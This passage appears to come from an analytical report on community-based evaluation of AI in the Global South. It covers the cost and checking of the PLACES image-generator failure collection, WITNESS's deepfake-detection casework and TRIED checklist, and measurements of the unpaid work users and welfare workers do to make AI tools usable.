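This estimate assumes that students were paid the same on average as supervisors, that the universities passed on the whole amount and that 524 is the right number of people. If the universities also paid the maximum of 60 supervisors, and Karnataka had its full 200 students, the range rises to about $3 to $3.70. That still excludes researchers' salaries, engineers, campus events, the counsellor and the computing needed to generate 12 images per prompt. A group planning its own project would therefore underestimate its costs if it multiplied $3 by the number of failures it wants to find.

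The estimate also counts every submission as a real failure. If independent reviewers confirmed only half of them, the cost per confirmed failure would double. Paying students by the prompt, as the African universities did, gives them a reason to submit doubtful cases.

A contest can look cheaper because most of the work is unpaid. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, sponsored by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, contains 4,216 tests of language models, drawn from the work of 307 people. According to Zindi, the platform that hosted the contest, five cash prizes totalled $5,000, or about $1.20 per test. Nearly all the contributors received no prize money.

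On average, the PLACES students earned $10 to $12.50 a week for about four successful submissions. Each one may have taken many attempts to find, but the paper does not report the students' hours, so readers cannot calculate their hourly pay.

### Checking the submissions

The 26,139 failures do not show how often the generators fail, because the paper does not report how many prompts the students tried without finding anything wrong. The students were also looking for failures, and ordinary users may rarely type such prompts. The study did not collect accounts from people who had come across such pictures in an advert or a schoolbook.

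The supervisors checked the submissions, but they worked for universities that had contracted to deliver 5,000 prompts each. The earlier contest was stricter, with five trained raters judging every pair. Of the 407 pairs in which participants had reported stereotypes or bias, at least one rater saw the problem in 150, and three or more did in only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they recognise as a stereotype, and note that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

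Outside raters would probably have rejected many of the harms that PLACES recorded, including the cat's eye. Raters would still be useful if they were chosen carefully. Several people from the same region who had submitted nothing themselves could judge a random sample, and the researchers could publish how often they agreed. Checking can remove most submissions. The African language-model benchmark received more than 42,000, and its organisers kept the 4,216 they could verify and reproduce.

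Rastogi and colleagues ran the pictures through ShieldGemma 2, a Google program that screens images, and it passed 55.5% of them as safe. This is weak evidence that the program failed, because it checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous material, not stereotypes. More surprisingly, it passed 85% of the pictures that students had labelled sexually explicit. Either the program misses a great deal or the students used the label for pictures that its designers would allow, and independent raters could also settle which is true.

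### Who took part and who kept control

All the participants were university students. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that this made them younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than their neighbours, and that teaching materials in English may have led them to write in English. Older or less educated residents might object to different pictures. Some students may also not have known the region their data is labelled with. Several of the Punjab prompts concern Jharkhand and Bihar, states on the other side of India, and someone from those states would need to check them.

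Google's *Amplify Initiative* (2025) recruited beyond the campus, working with 155 physicians, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other professionals in five African countries. They contributed to a set of 8,091 test queries in seven languages. Professionals may notice failures that students miss, but they are not a cross-section of the public.

Google had considerable influence over PLACES. Ten of the paper's 16 authors work at Google DeepMind or Google Research. No author lists any of the four partner universities as an affiliation, although the acknowledgements thank lecturers at all four. The students chose what to type and could explain what offended them, but the researchers designed the form, advised on the prompts and interpreted the results. A project in which the company makes the main decisions can be accused of participation-washing, even if it pays people and treats them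 well.

The prompts and annotations are public, without the participants' names. Anyone who wants to see the pictures has to ask the research team, which reviews each request. There are good reasons not to put thousands of offensive pictures online, but this restriction also means that a critic of Google's models needs permission from a team made up mostly of Google employees to check the main evidence. One of the partner universities, or an archive independent of the company, could hold a second copy of the pictures and decide on requests under the same safety rules.

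### The models tested and what happened to them

The students tested seven models. Three were Google's: Imagen 2, Imagen 2.5 and MUSE 2.2. The other four were versions of Stable Diffusion, which its developers release for others to run. The paper does not break down the failures by model, so readers cannot tell whether Google's models did better or worse than the others, or whether one old model produced most of the failures. The researchers hid the models' names on the form to avoid influencing the students, but they could have published the breakdown afterwards.

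The models were also old by the time the results came out in 2026. Three of the Stable Diffusion versions had already been used in the 2023 contest. The study with disability organisations used the newer Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Current generators may draw the Ewe surgeon correctly or may still draw a sheep. This is easy to test because the prompts are public, though people from the four regions would have to judge the new pictures.

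Neither the paper nor the developer's web page about the study reports a change to any model as a result of PLACES. Google may have used the findings internally, but outsiders cannot check. Aroyo and Smith-Loud said the contest's African round had helped to "identify and mitigate" harms, but they did not name a model or describe a fix.

Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) went further in *LIVS* by using community feedback to retrain an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. They worked with 30 community organisations for two years and collected 37,710 judgements about which of two pictures of public spaces was better on points such as accessibility and safety. The PLACES partners could more modestly ask for a list of the failures Google intends to fix and a second look at the same prompts once it has fixed them.

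## Judging deepfake detectors by the cases that journalists and activists bring

The students in PLACES went looking for failures, but journalists, fact-checkers and human rights activists run into them at work, when they have to decide whether a recording is genuine before publishing it or using it as evidence. Many of them try a deepfake detector, a program that estimates whether AI made or altered a picture, video or sound recording. If the detector gives no answer, or two detectors disagree, they have found a failure that the developers may never have seen.

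WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, has gathered such cases since March 2023 through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The Force connects people who have a suspect file with forensic specialists who can examine it. By 2024 it had 15 teams with about 40 specialists, who donate their time and software.

### From submission to answer

Newsrooms apply to the Force through an online form. According to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the investigative journalism network GIJN, the Force has limited capacity and focuses on "high-impact" clips. It mostly works with fact-checkers and local journalists who lack good detection tools, and is less likely to help large newspapers such as The New York Times.

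*IA contra fake news* (2026), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, describes one case that WITNESS handled. In March 2026, journalists at the international news agency AFP wanted to know whether a video of a bomb exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa was real. Their request reached Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas, through WITNESS. Mateus de Padua Vicente, a doctoral student there, tested the video with several programs. The software could analyse only still images, so he had to go through the video frame by frame.

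The smoke looked too smooth, and the light on it did not match the position of the sun. The buildings behind it were blurred, and so was the explosion at the moment it happened. Vicente reported that some frames were very likely artificial and that the video was probably fake. Compression can also smooth and blur a picture, so the smoothness and blur alone would have been weak evidence.

WITNESS explains the specialists' findings to the journalists in plain language, including anything that might have made the tools less reliable. The journalists then decide what to publish.

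### How many cases there are and how often the tools fail

WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* page describes the analysis as timely but doesn't give a turnaround time or a total number of cases. GIJN reported in 2024 that the pilot had analysed dozens of clips and studied six in depth, four of them sound recordings. The Campinas laboratory received 20 suspect videos in all of 2025 and had already analysed about 10 with WITNESS in the first months of 2026.

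*Overview of TRIED*, a brief by WITNESS, covers the first two years of its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%. Africa supplied 30% of the cases, Asia 28%, Europe 28% and Latin America 14%. Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of cases.

The brief does not give the number of cases behind these percentages. The smallest total that could produce all of them after rounding is 64, or 36 if WITNESS adjusted two figures to make its charts add up to 100%. The 36% could therefore represent as few as 13 failures.

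The 36% figure is also not an error rate. WITNESS counts the other 64% of cases as solved, but a detector can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and WITNESS does not report in the brief how many of the answers anyone later confirmed. In its *Expression of interest* form for new members, WITNESS says that the Force takes on "some of the most difficult deepfake cases", so the same tools would probably fail less often on an average file.

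Most newsrooms don't have the same tools. In Mexico, journalists ran two versions of a picture of President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labelled the original photograph as manipulated. The Force's specialists, using better software, identified the altered version.

### Why detectors fail on real recordings

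Developers train a detector on files labelled as real or AI-generated so that it learns to recognise small traces that generators leave, such as odd textures or edges. It works best on new files that resemble the training files. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), WITNESS's main report on detection, gives the example of a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president. The man spoke straight to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise. Detectors are very accurate under these conditions.

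Fact-checkers rarely receive files like this. Social networks and messaging apps compress videos to make the files smaller, which discards fine detail that often contains the traces a detector needs. Each time someone downloads and reposts a video, it can lose more detail. The Force received a video said to show the president of the Philippines using cocaine, but the picture quality was too poor for the tools to work. The software therefore could not help settle the accusation, and its failure is not evidence that the video was real.

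Some files are recordings of other recordings. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of Israeli strikes on a Tehran street that someone made by filming a monitor playing security-camera footage. Another weakness the clip exposed is that many detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions and fires, which is common in wartime.

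Sound causes different problems. The specialists were more confident in their results for a clip attributed to Russia's president because it had one speaker and no background noise. In a clip attributed to Georgia's president, loud music covered the traces they were looking for.

Overlapping voices made it harder to analyse a supposed phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer. When two people talk at once, one voice can hide signs of manipulation in the other. If one voice is real and the other cloned, the detector may also mislabel the whole recording. The recording was probably the alleged call between the member of parliament Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, which circulated during India's 2024 election. If so, the tools still found signs of manipulation. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported that WITNESS had used detectors from the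 company DeepMedia and found large spikes in the score at several points. WITNESS called this significant evidence of AI manipulation "in some form". Logically Facts, which had also used another tool, went further and called the conversation synthetic.

Detectors also do worse on languages and kinds of sound that are missing from their training data. Some tools could not analyse a leaked recording attributed to a former prime minister of Cambodia because they did not support Khmer, as anlen (2025) explains in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*. In an earlier post for WITNESS, anlen describes a supposed conversation between Sudanese army leaders that nobody analysed because the available teams could not process Arabic. Tools that support a language may still have trouble with its regional varieties, as specialists found with Bolivian Spanish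 and Libyan Arabic. Detectors could not reach a conclusion about another recording from Sudan, which seemed to be a walkie-talkie conversation, because radio changes the frequencies in a voice and they had not been trained on radio recordings.

A specialist who doesn't know the language spoken in a recording cannot easily catch the software's mistakes. Wojciak and anlen report that in several cases the specialists had to rely on the tools alone because they didn't know the language. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a recording said to be of Evo Morales, a former president of Bolivia, and helped confirm that it was authentic.

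### Genuine recordings that look or sound fake

Fact-checkers often need to show that a recording is genuine, which is harder than finding signs of manipulation. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that was evidence in a court case against protesters. Specialists found that the detector had reacted to ordinary edits, which blurred parts of the picture and added a red circle around an important detail. A court that relied on the software alone might have rejected the video for the wrong reason.

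Politicians can also exploit the public's uncertainty. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The video showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter from several camera angles, and the Force's specialists confirmed it was authentic. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports on a talk by Sam Gregory, then the head of WITNESS, about three disputed recordings. Two turned out to be real, and the Force never settled the third. A test made up only of fakes would therefore not measure how well a detector recognizes real recordings, which is much of what fact-checkers need it to do.

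### From casework to the TRIED checklist

WITNESS turned these experiences into a set of criteria for detectors. In November 2024 anlen published a first version with six considerations. The full report followed in April 2025 under the name TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. In the 2026 conference version, anlen and Wojciak explain that they examined the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025, then used the themes they found to interview fact-checkers and the forensic teams. They also reviewed existing ways of evaluating detectors. The six criteria are:

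- **Real-world performance:** the tool copes with compressed, noisy and unfamiliar files.
- **Transparency:** it explains its results and limits in terms the user can understand.
- **Accessibility:** the intended users can afford it and operate it, even with a poor internet connection.
- **Fairness:** it works across languages, regions and skin tones.
- **Durability:** its developers keep it up to date, and withdraw it if they stop.
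- **Integration:** it fits in with other ways of checking a recording, such as interviewing witnesses or comparing satellite images.

Individual cases correspond to specific checklist items. One is whether an audio detector's training data included walkie-talkie conversations, and others cover low resolution, social media compression and people talking over each other.

TRIED is a checklist that developers fill in about their own tools, although it is called a benchmark, which usually means a standard test that produces comparable scores. Its score does not measure how often a detector is right. Developers give themselves three points for each "yes", two for a "to do" with a justification and one for a "no" with a justification. The maximum is 177, and a tool that scores above 143 counts as "truly effective".

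The scoring gives generous credit for planned work. A developer who answered "to do" to every item, with a sentence of justification each time, would get 118 points, which counts as "moderately effective" on the scale, without having completed a single item. Some items cover testing the tool on real deceptive content, but a developer can earn those points by running the test, whatever the result.

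The checklist is more useful as questions for a buyer. Before paying for a subscription, a newsroom in Phnom Penh could ask whether the developers trained the tool on Khmer and on files from messaging apps, when they last updated it, and what it does when it cannot reach a conclusion. The newsroom should also ask to see the test results.

### What a measured comparison would need

Casework is good at finding conditions that developers have overlooked. Someone designing a test in a laboratory might never think of walkie-talkies, and the people who bring the cases know how a wrong answer would harm them. But the cases are few, WITNESS selects them partly for difficulty, and often nobody learns the right answer.

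These cases also make it hard to separate causes. In a video of a Ghanaian politician, the specialists thought that heavy compression and darker skin had together made the detectors less reliable. They may well be right, since popular training sets, as they noted, consist largely of white faces. But one video cannot show how much each factor contributed.

The published figures also don't show how much worse detectors do in poorer countries. WITNESS argues that there is a "detection equity gap", with tools failing most where people most need them, but its brief does not break down the failures by region or language. Detectors also struggle with famous English speakers. DW, the German broadcaster, got mixed results when it ran open-source detectors on a clip attributed to the American vice-president JD Vance. Poynter (2024) tried four free tools on an automated phone call that imitated President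 Joe Biden's voice, and only one identified it as probably AI-generated. The man who made the recording admitted it, so the right answer is known. Such cases are valuable, but one recording is not enough to rank four tools.

A proper comparison would start with recordings whose origin is certain. Researchers could record 200 volunteers speaking Khmer, Sudanese Arabic and other languages from the casework, and clone the voices of half of them with their permission. They would then make five versions of each recording:

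- the clean original
- a copy sent through a messaging app
- a copy with background music
- a copy with a second person talking
- a copy re-recorded from a loudspeaker

Every detector would analyse the same 1,000 files. If a detector correctly labelled 95% of the originals but only 60% of the messaging-app copies, the compression would explain the difference. For video, the researchers could compress clips of lighter- and darker-skinned speakers by the same amount and compare the detectors' errors on each group.

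The results should list false alarms, missed fakes and refusals to answer separately. Suppose one detector answers for 60 of 100 files and gets 57 right, while another answers for all 100 and gets 80 right. The first is right 95% of the time when it answers, but gives the user no answer on 40 files. A newsroom might prefer the first if it has time to interview witnesses and the second if its deadline is an hour away.

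The researchers would have to keep the files private so that developers could not train on them, and they would have to add new fakes as generators improve. They should also compare fact-checkers working with and without each tool and record how long they take, as the TRIED checklist recommends.

According to anlen and Wojciak, tests using the Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark found that both commercial and open-source detectors performed poorly on deepfakes that had circulated online. The open-source detectors improved significantly after further training on such examples. Files from casework could therefore help developers improve their detectors, if the people who submitted the files agreed to this use.

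### Adoption, and detectors in 2026

After the Force received noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of its teams updated their models to handle background noise. WITNESS has not published accuracy figures from before and after the updates.

In its *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025), WITNESS asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, to use frameworks such as the TRIED checklist in its standards for detecting AI-generated content. The request does not show that the agency agreed. Employees of Google, Microsoft, Intel and DeepMedia commented on drafts of TRIED, but this does not mean that their companies adopted it.

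There is little evidence on how well detectors work in 2026. Wojciak and anlen warned in December 2025 that new video generators, such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, were making longer and more convincing scenes. In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that detection tools "frequently failed" to identify them. The entry is an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, and it doesn't name the tools or give a failure rate.

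On 24 September 2026, WITNESS announced in *News and Events* that it was setting up its first regional Force, in Brazil, for the October election. Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic specialists would work on the cases, which should reduce the language problem. The new Force could also fill some of the gaps in the figures by publishing how many requests it received, how long it took to answer each one, how many answers were inconclusive and how many later proved wrong.

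## Measuring the unpaid work of making AI systems usable

An accuracy test of a deepfake detector would not measure the time a student spent going through the Haifa video frame by frame. Users, local staff and organisations do similar work with chatbots, translation programs and welfare apps, mostly without extra pay or record-keeping. Researchers have begun to count the people who do this adaptation work but rarely measure their hours.

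### What people do, and how it differs from data labelling

Suppose a shopkeeper in western Kenya asks a chatbot about a supplier's contract in a mixture of Swahili and English. The chatbot misinterprets the question, so she repeats it in formal English. The connection drops, and she pays for the data to send it again. The answer refers to British law, so she looks up the Kenyan rule herself. The company's records show only that a customer asked the same thing three times, and leave out her work in switching languages, rephrasing the question and checking the answer.

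Some people do this work on behalf of others. A legal adviser, for example, may correct a machine translation before a client signs anything. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, recounts a Google study in Thai clinics, where software that screened for diabetic eye disease could not handle the clinics' low-quality photographs, so staff who already had too many patients had to take more pictures of each patient. Local groups also make recordings and word lists so that a system can work in their language.

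Data labellers may do the same tasks as the shopkeeper, but a company or contractor hires them, decides what they should label and pays them. The shopkeeper has no contract and nobody to bill. The students in PLACES were closer to labellers, since their universities paid them for their prompts.

Employers easily overlook adaptation work. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Ming et al., 2026), a study of village health workers in India, draws on Star and Strauss's argument that the visibility of work depends on what an institution chooses to count, not on the work itself. The Indian health system counts referrals and completed forms, but not the effort of persuading a reluctant mother-in-law.

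### The alignment debt survey

In *Alignment Debt* (2025), Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys of YUX Design tried to measure the burden on ordinary users. They surveyed 411 people who use AI tools, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and X and through university and professional networks. In one question, they asked what "challenges and/or concerns" people had with AI tools and let them tick several answers. They sorted the answers into four kinds of debt and scored 385 of the respondents.

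| Kind of debt | Answers that counted | Share of the 385 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands my accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; is biased; feels judgmental or rude | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger internet signal; takes too long to load | 43.1% |
| Epistemic (to do with knowledge) | Gives wrong answers; shares misinformation; does not show its sources or reasoning | 33.8% |
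| Interaction | I struggle with prompting or being understood | 14.0% |

Respondents counted toward a category if they ticked at least one item in it. About two-thirds fell into a single category, 27% into two, 6% into three and 2% into all four. The most common complaints were that the tools needed a stronger signal and that they misunderstood the user's accent or language, each from about 29% of people. In the epistemic category, 19% complained of missing sources or reasoning and only 9% of wrong answers.

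These are counts of complaints, and a complaint does not always mean extra work. Someone who ticked "It is biased" may have rephrased a question ten times or simply carried on. Slow answers may come from the company's servers rather than a Kenyan phone network.

Infrastructural debt was more common in Kenya than in Nigeria (47.0% against 33.9%), and so was interaction debt (17.4% against 6.1%). The two countries were similar on the other kinds. Making four comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, and Oyemike and colleagues did not correct for this. With the correction they use elsewhere in the paper, the difference in interaction debt would still be significant (p = 0.024), but the difference in infrastructural debt would not (p = 0.069). The Kenyan respondents were also younger, so either gap may reflect differences in who answered the survey more than differences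 between the countries.

### Did everyone really have alignment debt?

Oyemike and colleagues report that every person they scored had at least one kind of debt. This follows from how they chose whom to score. Of the 411 respondents, they left out six who had ticked only a concern about privacy and 20 who had ticked only "other". None of the other respondents seems to have left the question blank, so they had all ticked something that counted as debt.

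Of all 411 people, 93.7% have debt. The paper also reports that 97.6% of the full sample mentioned some challenge, which implies about ten mentioned none. Those ten must have been among the 20 who chose "other", and may have written there that they had no complaints.

Even 93.7% is hard to interpret. The question presented a list of problems, and the published coding scheme includes no answer for people who had none. Most students in Toronto would probably tick something on the same list. The survey had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show how much of the burden comes from using these tools in Kenya or Nigeria. Complaints about accents and weak signals probably depend more on place than complaints about missing sources do.

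The respondents were also unusual. Of the 411, 95% were under 35, 85% had a university or other tertiary education and 79% used AI every day. The survey was in English and French, which excluded Kenyans who read only Swahili. Oyemike and colleagues expect older and less educated people to have more trouble than the respondents did, which is plausible. But people with complaints may have been keener to answer, and daily users run into more faults than occasional ones. Hardly anyone who had given up on the tools took part. The burden on the wider population could therefore be higher or lower than the survey found.

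The researchers also discarded most of the responses, keeping 411 of the 2,327 they received from the original four countries. Dropping Ghana and Senegal, which had too few respondents, accounts for only 66 of the 1,916 discarded. The researchers removed duplicates and suspected fraud and reviewed answers completed too quickly, but they do not report how many responses each check eliminated. Strict checks are sensible for a survey that anyone can find online, but without these numbers readers cannot tell whether the checks also removed many genuine respondents, such as people who share an internet connection.

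### What the checking rates show

The survey directly measured only one kind of adaptation work, checking answers against another source. About 85% of respondents said they did this, most often with Google. The share was 91.5% among respondents with epistemic debt and 80.8% among those without it, a statistically significant difference after correction (p = 0.037).

Oyemike and colleagues conclude that unreliable answers lead people to check them. But people who check are also more likely to discover that an answer was wrong, so the causation could run the other way. People who care about sources will also tend both to complain when they are missing and to look them up. To separate these explanations, researchers could give half of a group a chatbot that lists local sources and the other half one that doesn't, then time how long each person spends checking.

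People with more kinds of debt also consulted more sources. The average rose from 1.48 sources for people with one kind to 1.64 for two, 1.95 for three and 3.50 for four, though only six people were in the last group. The median person in each of the first three groups used just one source. The overall correlation is 0.147, so the number of kinds of debt accounts for about 2% of the variation in how people rank by number of sources consulted. The trend remained when the researchers left out the six people with four kinds, but it may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Both measures count ticks on lists, so anyone who answers more thoroughly would score higher on both.

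Respondents with infrastructural debt checked slightly less often than others (80.7% against 87.2%), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.331). Oyemike and colleagues suggest that a bad connection makes checking harder too, which is plausible.

The survey did not measure time, so a glance at Google and an afternoon in a library each count as one source. The researchers acknowledge that their data are self-reported and recommend that developers track checking time and data costs for each task. The survey is decent evidence that complaints are common among young, educated users in two countries, but it does not show how much work these users do.

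### People who adapt systems for others

Much adaptation happens before an ordinary user sees an answer. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight systems for education, health, agriculture and law, used in seven countries and 18 languages. In June and July 2025, the researchers interviewed 10 AI developers and seven domain experts who connected the developers with field staff and users.

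One project, which the researchers call ReadAI, records the mistakes children make when reading aloud in Hindi or Marathi. Ordinary speech recognition was trained on adults and tends to correct such mistakes, so the organisation built its own model from about 2,500 hours of recordings of 180,000 children. It first used noise-cancelling microphones, found that the model failed in noisy surroundings, and had to collect the recordings again. Besides trained annotators, 2,900 volunteers labelled 33,000 samples in 475 hours, or about 10 minutes per volunteer and 52 seconds per sample. Paid labelling and adaptation work were probably the same task here, done by different people on different terms.

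Shiksha Copilot writes lesson plans for Indian schools, and teachers had to review about 800 plans for each of six grades in every state, or about 4,800 per state. If each review took 15 minutes, which is a guess, that would be about 1,200 hours per state. Teachers must repeat the review whenever the curriculum changes, and one of the project's domain experts doubted that this could continue in the long run. Some errors were cultural. The AI often gave Caesar salad as an example of vitamins in everyday food, though few children in rural India have eaten it.

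The table lists who did the main tasks and what Dennison and colleagues reveal about pay.

| Task | Who did it | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling recordings of children (ReadAI) | Volunteers and trained annotators | None implied for volunteers; not stated for annotators |
| Reviewing lesson plans (Shiksha Copilot) | Teachers | Not stated |
| Checking every answer to cataract patients (CataractBot) | Doctors | Not stated |
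| Answering questions that stumped a health workers' chatbot (ASHABot) | Local experts with other duties | Not stated |
| Training farmers and passing on their complaints (VetBot) | Field volunteers | None implied |
| Answering mothers' medical and urgent questions (PROMPTS) | A dedicated help desk | Staffed service; amounts not stated |
| Drafting and correcting court translations (LegalTranslateAI) | Expert court translators | Not stated |

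Teachers, doctors and translators presumably have salaries, but their work making AI systems usable may still be unpaid. A school pays a teacher to review lesson plans if it frees two afternoons for the task, but not if the teacher does it at home in the evening. An investigator therefore needs to ask which duties, if any, people dropped to make time.

When ASHABot, a chatbot for health workers, could not answer a question, it forwarded the question to local experts over WhatsApp and combined their replies. Nobody had set aside time for this work, so the busy experts often answered too late, and some health workers had to leave patients without guidance. Meena, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, interviewed health workers and their supervisors. The supervisors learned from answering the questions but worried about the extra workload and about being held responsible. CataractBot,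 by contrast, fitted into doctors' existing work because they had already been supporting patients over WhatsApp.

A team can also pass its adaptation work to users. VetBot, which advises livestock farmers, failed to recognise some of the words that farmers in Tamil Nadu use for "fever". The developers added dialect words to the system's instructions until there were too many, and then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat, a better-funded project, made a glossary that converts Bhojpuri words into Hindi, which AI models handle better. The team has to write the glossary once and keep it up to date. Farmers who have to translate their own words must do so for every question, and can't if they don't know the standard word.

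The interviews are better evidence of which tasks exist than of how much work they take. Most of the accounts come from people who build or run the systems, and the 475 volunteer hours are the only measurement of staff or volunteer time. Two of the four authors had also helped develop three of the eight projects, though they did not conduct interviews about their own work and were not interviewed for the study.

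### Welfare workers and facial recognition in India

India's 1.4 million Anganwadi workers run local centres that provide food, health checks and preschool classes to young children, pregnant women and new mothers. They record this work in a government app called Poshan Tracker. Since July 2025 they have also had to scan a woman's face when she collects rations. A Google tool in the app detects a face in the picture, and an undisclosed system then compares it with the woman's photograph in the Aadhaar identity database. The Aadhaar photograph may be many years old, and faces change with age and pregnancy.

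In Decode's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026), Neelam, a worker in Bihar, responds to a failed match by asking the woman to take off her headscarf, wipe away sweat or move nearer the door, and then trying again. Scanning one woman took nearly 10 minutes. In weeks when scans are due, Neelam spends more than four hours a day on them.

The reporter, Hera Rizwan, also surveyed 163 workers in several states. Rizwan (2026) reports in *How I Investigated the Use of Facial Recognition* that each attempt took over three minutes and that the scans added more than three hours to the working day. Three-quarters of the workers had frequent network failures, and over 80% wanted the government to abolish the scans. Rizwan distributed the survey mainly through workers' unions and says that it does not represent the whole workforce. Workers in Karnataka had publicly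 protested against the scans, so union members may have been more critical than others.

The three-hour figure also needs careful interpretation. At three minutes per attempt, it would allow for 60 attempts a day. The programme serves 47.3 million people, or about 34 per worker, so each worker would be scanning everyone nearly twice a day. Neelam's account suggests that scanning is concentrated in certain weeks. The figure may be high because the survey question covered time spent on the rest of the app as well as on facial recognition. There is no statistical basis for multiplying three hours by 1.4 million workers to get a national total.

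Some of the costs are easier to check. Anna, a worker in Jharkhand, earns 10,500 rupees a month and spends nearly 1,000 of them taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is strong enough. Workers spend about 300 rupees a month on phone credit, or 3,600 a year, of which the government reimburses 2,000, often late. If Anna spends the usual amount on credit, the scans and the app cost her about 1,130 rupees a month after reimbursement, or 11% of her pay. She may use some of that credit for private calls, but travel alone costs her nearly 10% of her pay.

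Colleagues also take on extra work. Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven staff in a remote district of Andhra Pradesh for *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens*. One of them, Savitri, often rides up to three kilometres on her own two-wheeler to find a signal and gets no money for it. While she is away, her helper looks after the children, cooks and cleans alone. A time sheet for Savitri would not include the helper's extra work.

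The government argues that Poshan Tracker saves labour. Its press office, the Press Information Bureau, says workers previously had to keep 11 registers by hand. That was a burden, and a fair calculation would subtract any time the app has saved. The saving disappears if workers still fill in the registers or have to enter the same facts elsewhere. BehanBox's *From Caregivers to Data Workers* (2025) reports that workers in Tamil Nadu use two apps to track the same welfare schemes, because the state found the central government's app inadequate and launched its own.

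Supervisors told workers to remove people who repeatedly failed the scan so that the dashboard would show 100% completion. In Jharkhand, Shyamla Devi had to remove at least four children. She still feeds them from what her centre receives, but the dashboard doesn't show the children or the food they get. Registration, which comes before the scan, requires documents, a phone linked to Aadhaar and one-time passwords, and Scroll.in reports that these requirements excluded members of a small Birhor community. A survey of the effort needed to use a system will miss people who could not use it.

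### How to calculate what the work costs

An organisation can estimate the cost with a diary and some arithmetic. It should start with one task, such as correcting translated letters, and count everyone who does it, including helpers. A random sample of these people would then write down their minutes on several randomly chosen days, with separate entries for rephrasing, retrying, checking and correcting. If the app keeps a log, the number of retries can serve as a check on the diaries. The organisation should subtract the time the same task took before the system arrived, or takes with a system that works well. What remains goes into a formula:

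monthly cost = people × (extra hours per person × hourly wage + extra data charges + travel and other expenses)

The figures in this example are invented. A charity has 50 advisers who use a chatbot to draft letters in a language it handles badly. Each adviser spends 40 minutes a day correcting drafts. They used to spend 10 minutes a day correcting each other's letters, so the extra time is 30 minutes a day, or 10 hours over a month of 20 working days. At $3 an hour, plus $2 a month for mobile data, each adviser's cost is $32 a month. For all 50 it is $1,600 a month, or $19,200 a year.

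The charity should also publish a range. If the diaries suggest that the true extra time is between 20 and 40 minutes, the monthly cost is between $1,100 and $2,100.

The value of the unpaid work depends heavily on the wage used to calculate it, which raises a question of fairness. The 50 advisers spend 500 extra hours a month, worth $1,500 at their own wage but $15,000 at $30 an hour. Using local wages makes it look cheap to leave the work to poor people, so the charity should report the hours first and the money second. It could also ask what the vendor would have to pay its own staff or a contractor to fix the drafts, which would be more useful in a negotiation. Where people have no wage, as with many of the women queuing at Neelam's centre, the hours may be the only fair measure.

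Data charges should be counted separately because people pay them in cash. In *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in a low-income part of Cape Town. They gave each participant 200 rand (about $12) in airtime for trying out AI tools and another 300 rand (about $18) for taking part. Each workshop lasted six to seven hours, so the 300 rand came to roughly a dollar an hour for someone who attended all three. Listing the airtime separately shows that it covered an expense and was not pay.

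The calculation gives a figure for work that the vendor's price leaves out, but it does not show whether the system is worth having. If the chatbot saves each adviser an hour of drafting a day, the charity still gains time after the corrections.

### Have newer models reduced the work?

Better models have already made some adaptation work unnecessary. The developers of PROMPTS, a service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message, trained their own language model because commercial ones were poor at several African languages. Dennison and colleagues report that commercial models later outperformed it in Swahili. The developers did not regret starting early, and one said that waiting a year for better models could have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers.

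Progress was uneven between languages. In mid-2025 a domain expert at FarmerChat said that models supported many of India's major languages, though imperfectly. In Ethiopia, the expert said, models supported Amharic to some extent but mostly did not support Oromo. Models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but no speech recognition existed for it, which mattered because many farmers would rather speak than type. Models have advanced a great deal since those interviews, so some of these gaps may have closed.

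An organisation can measure this work in its own language by keeping a set of, say, 50 real requests, including voice messages, with the users' permission. Each time a new model appears, local speakers would try the same requests on the old and new models and record how many minutes and attempts they need to get a usable answer. This would measure the burden more directly than a general accuracy score.

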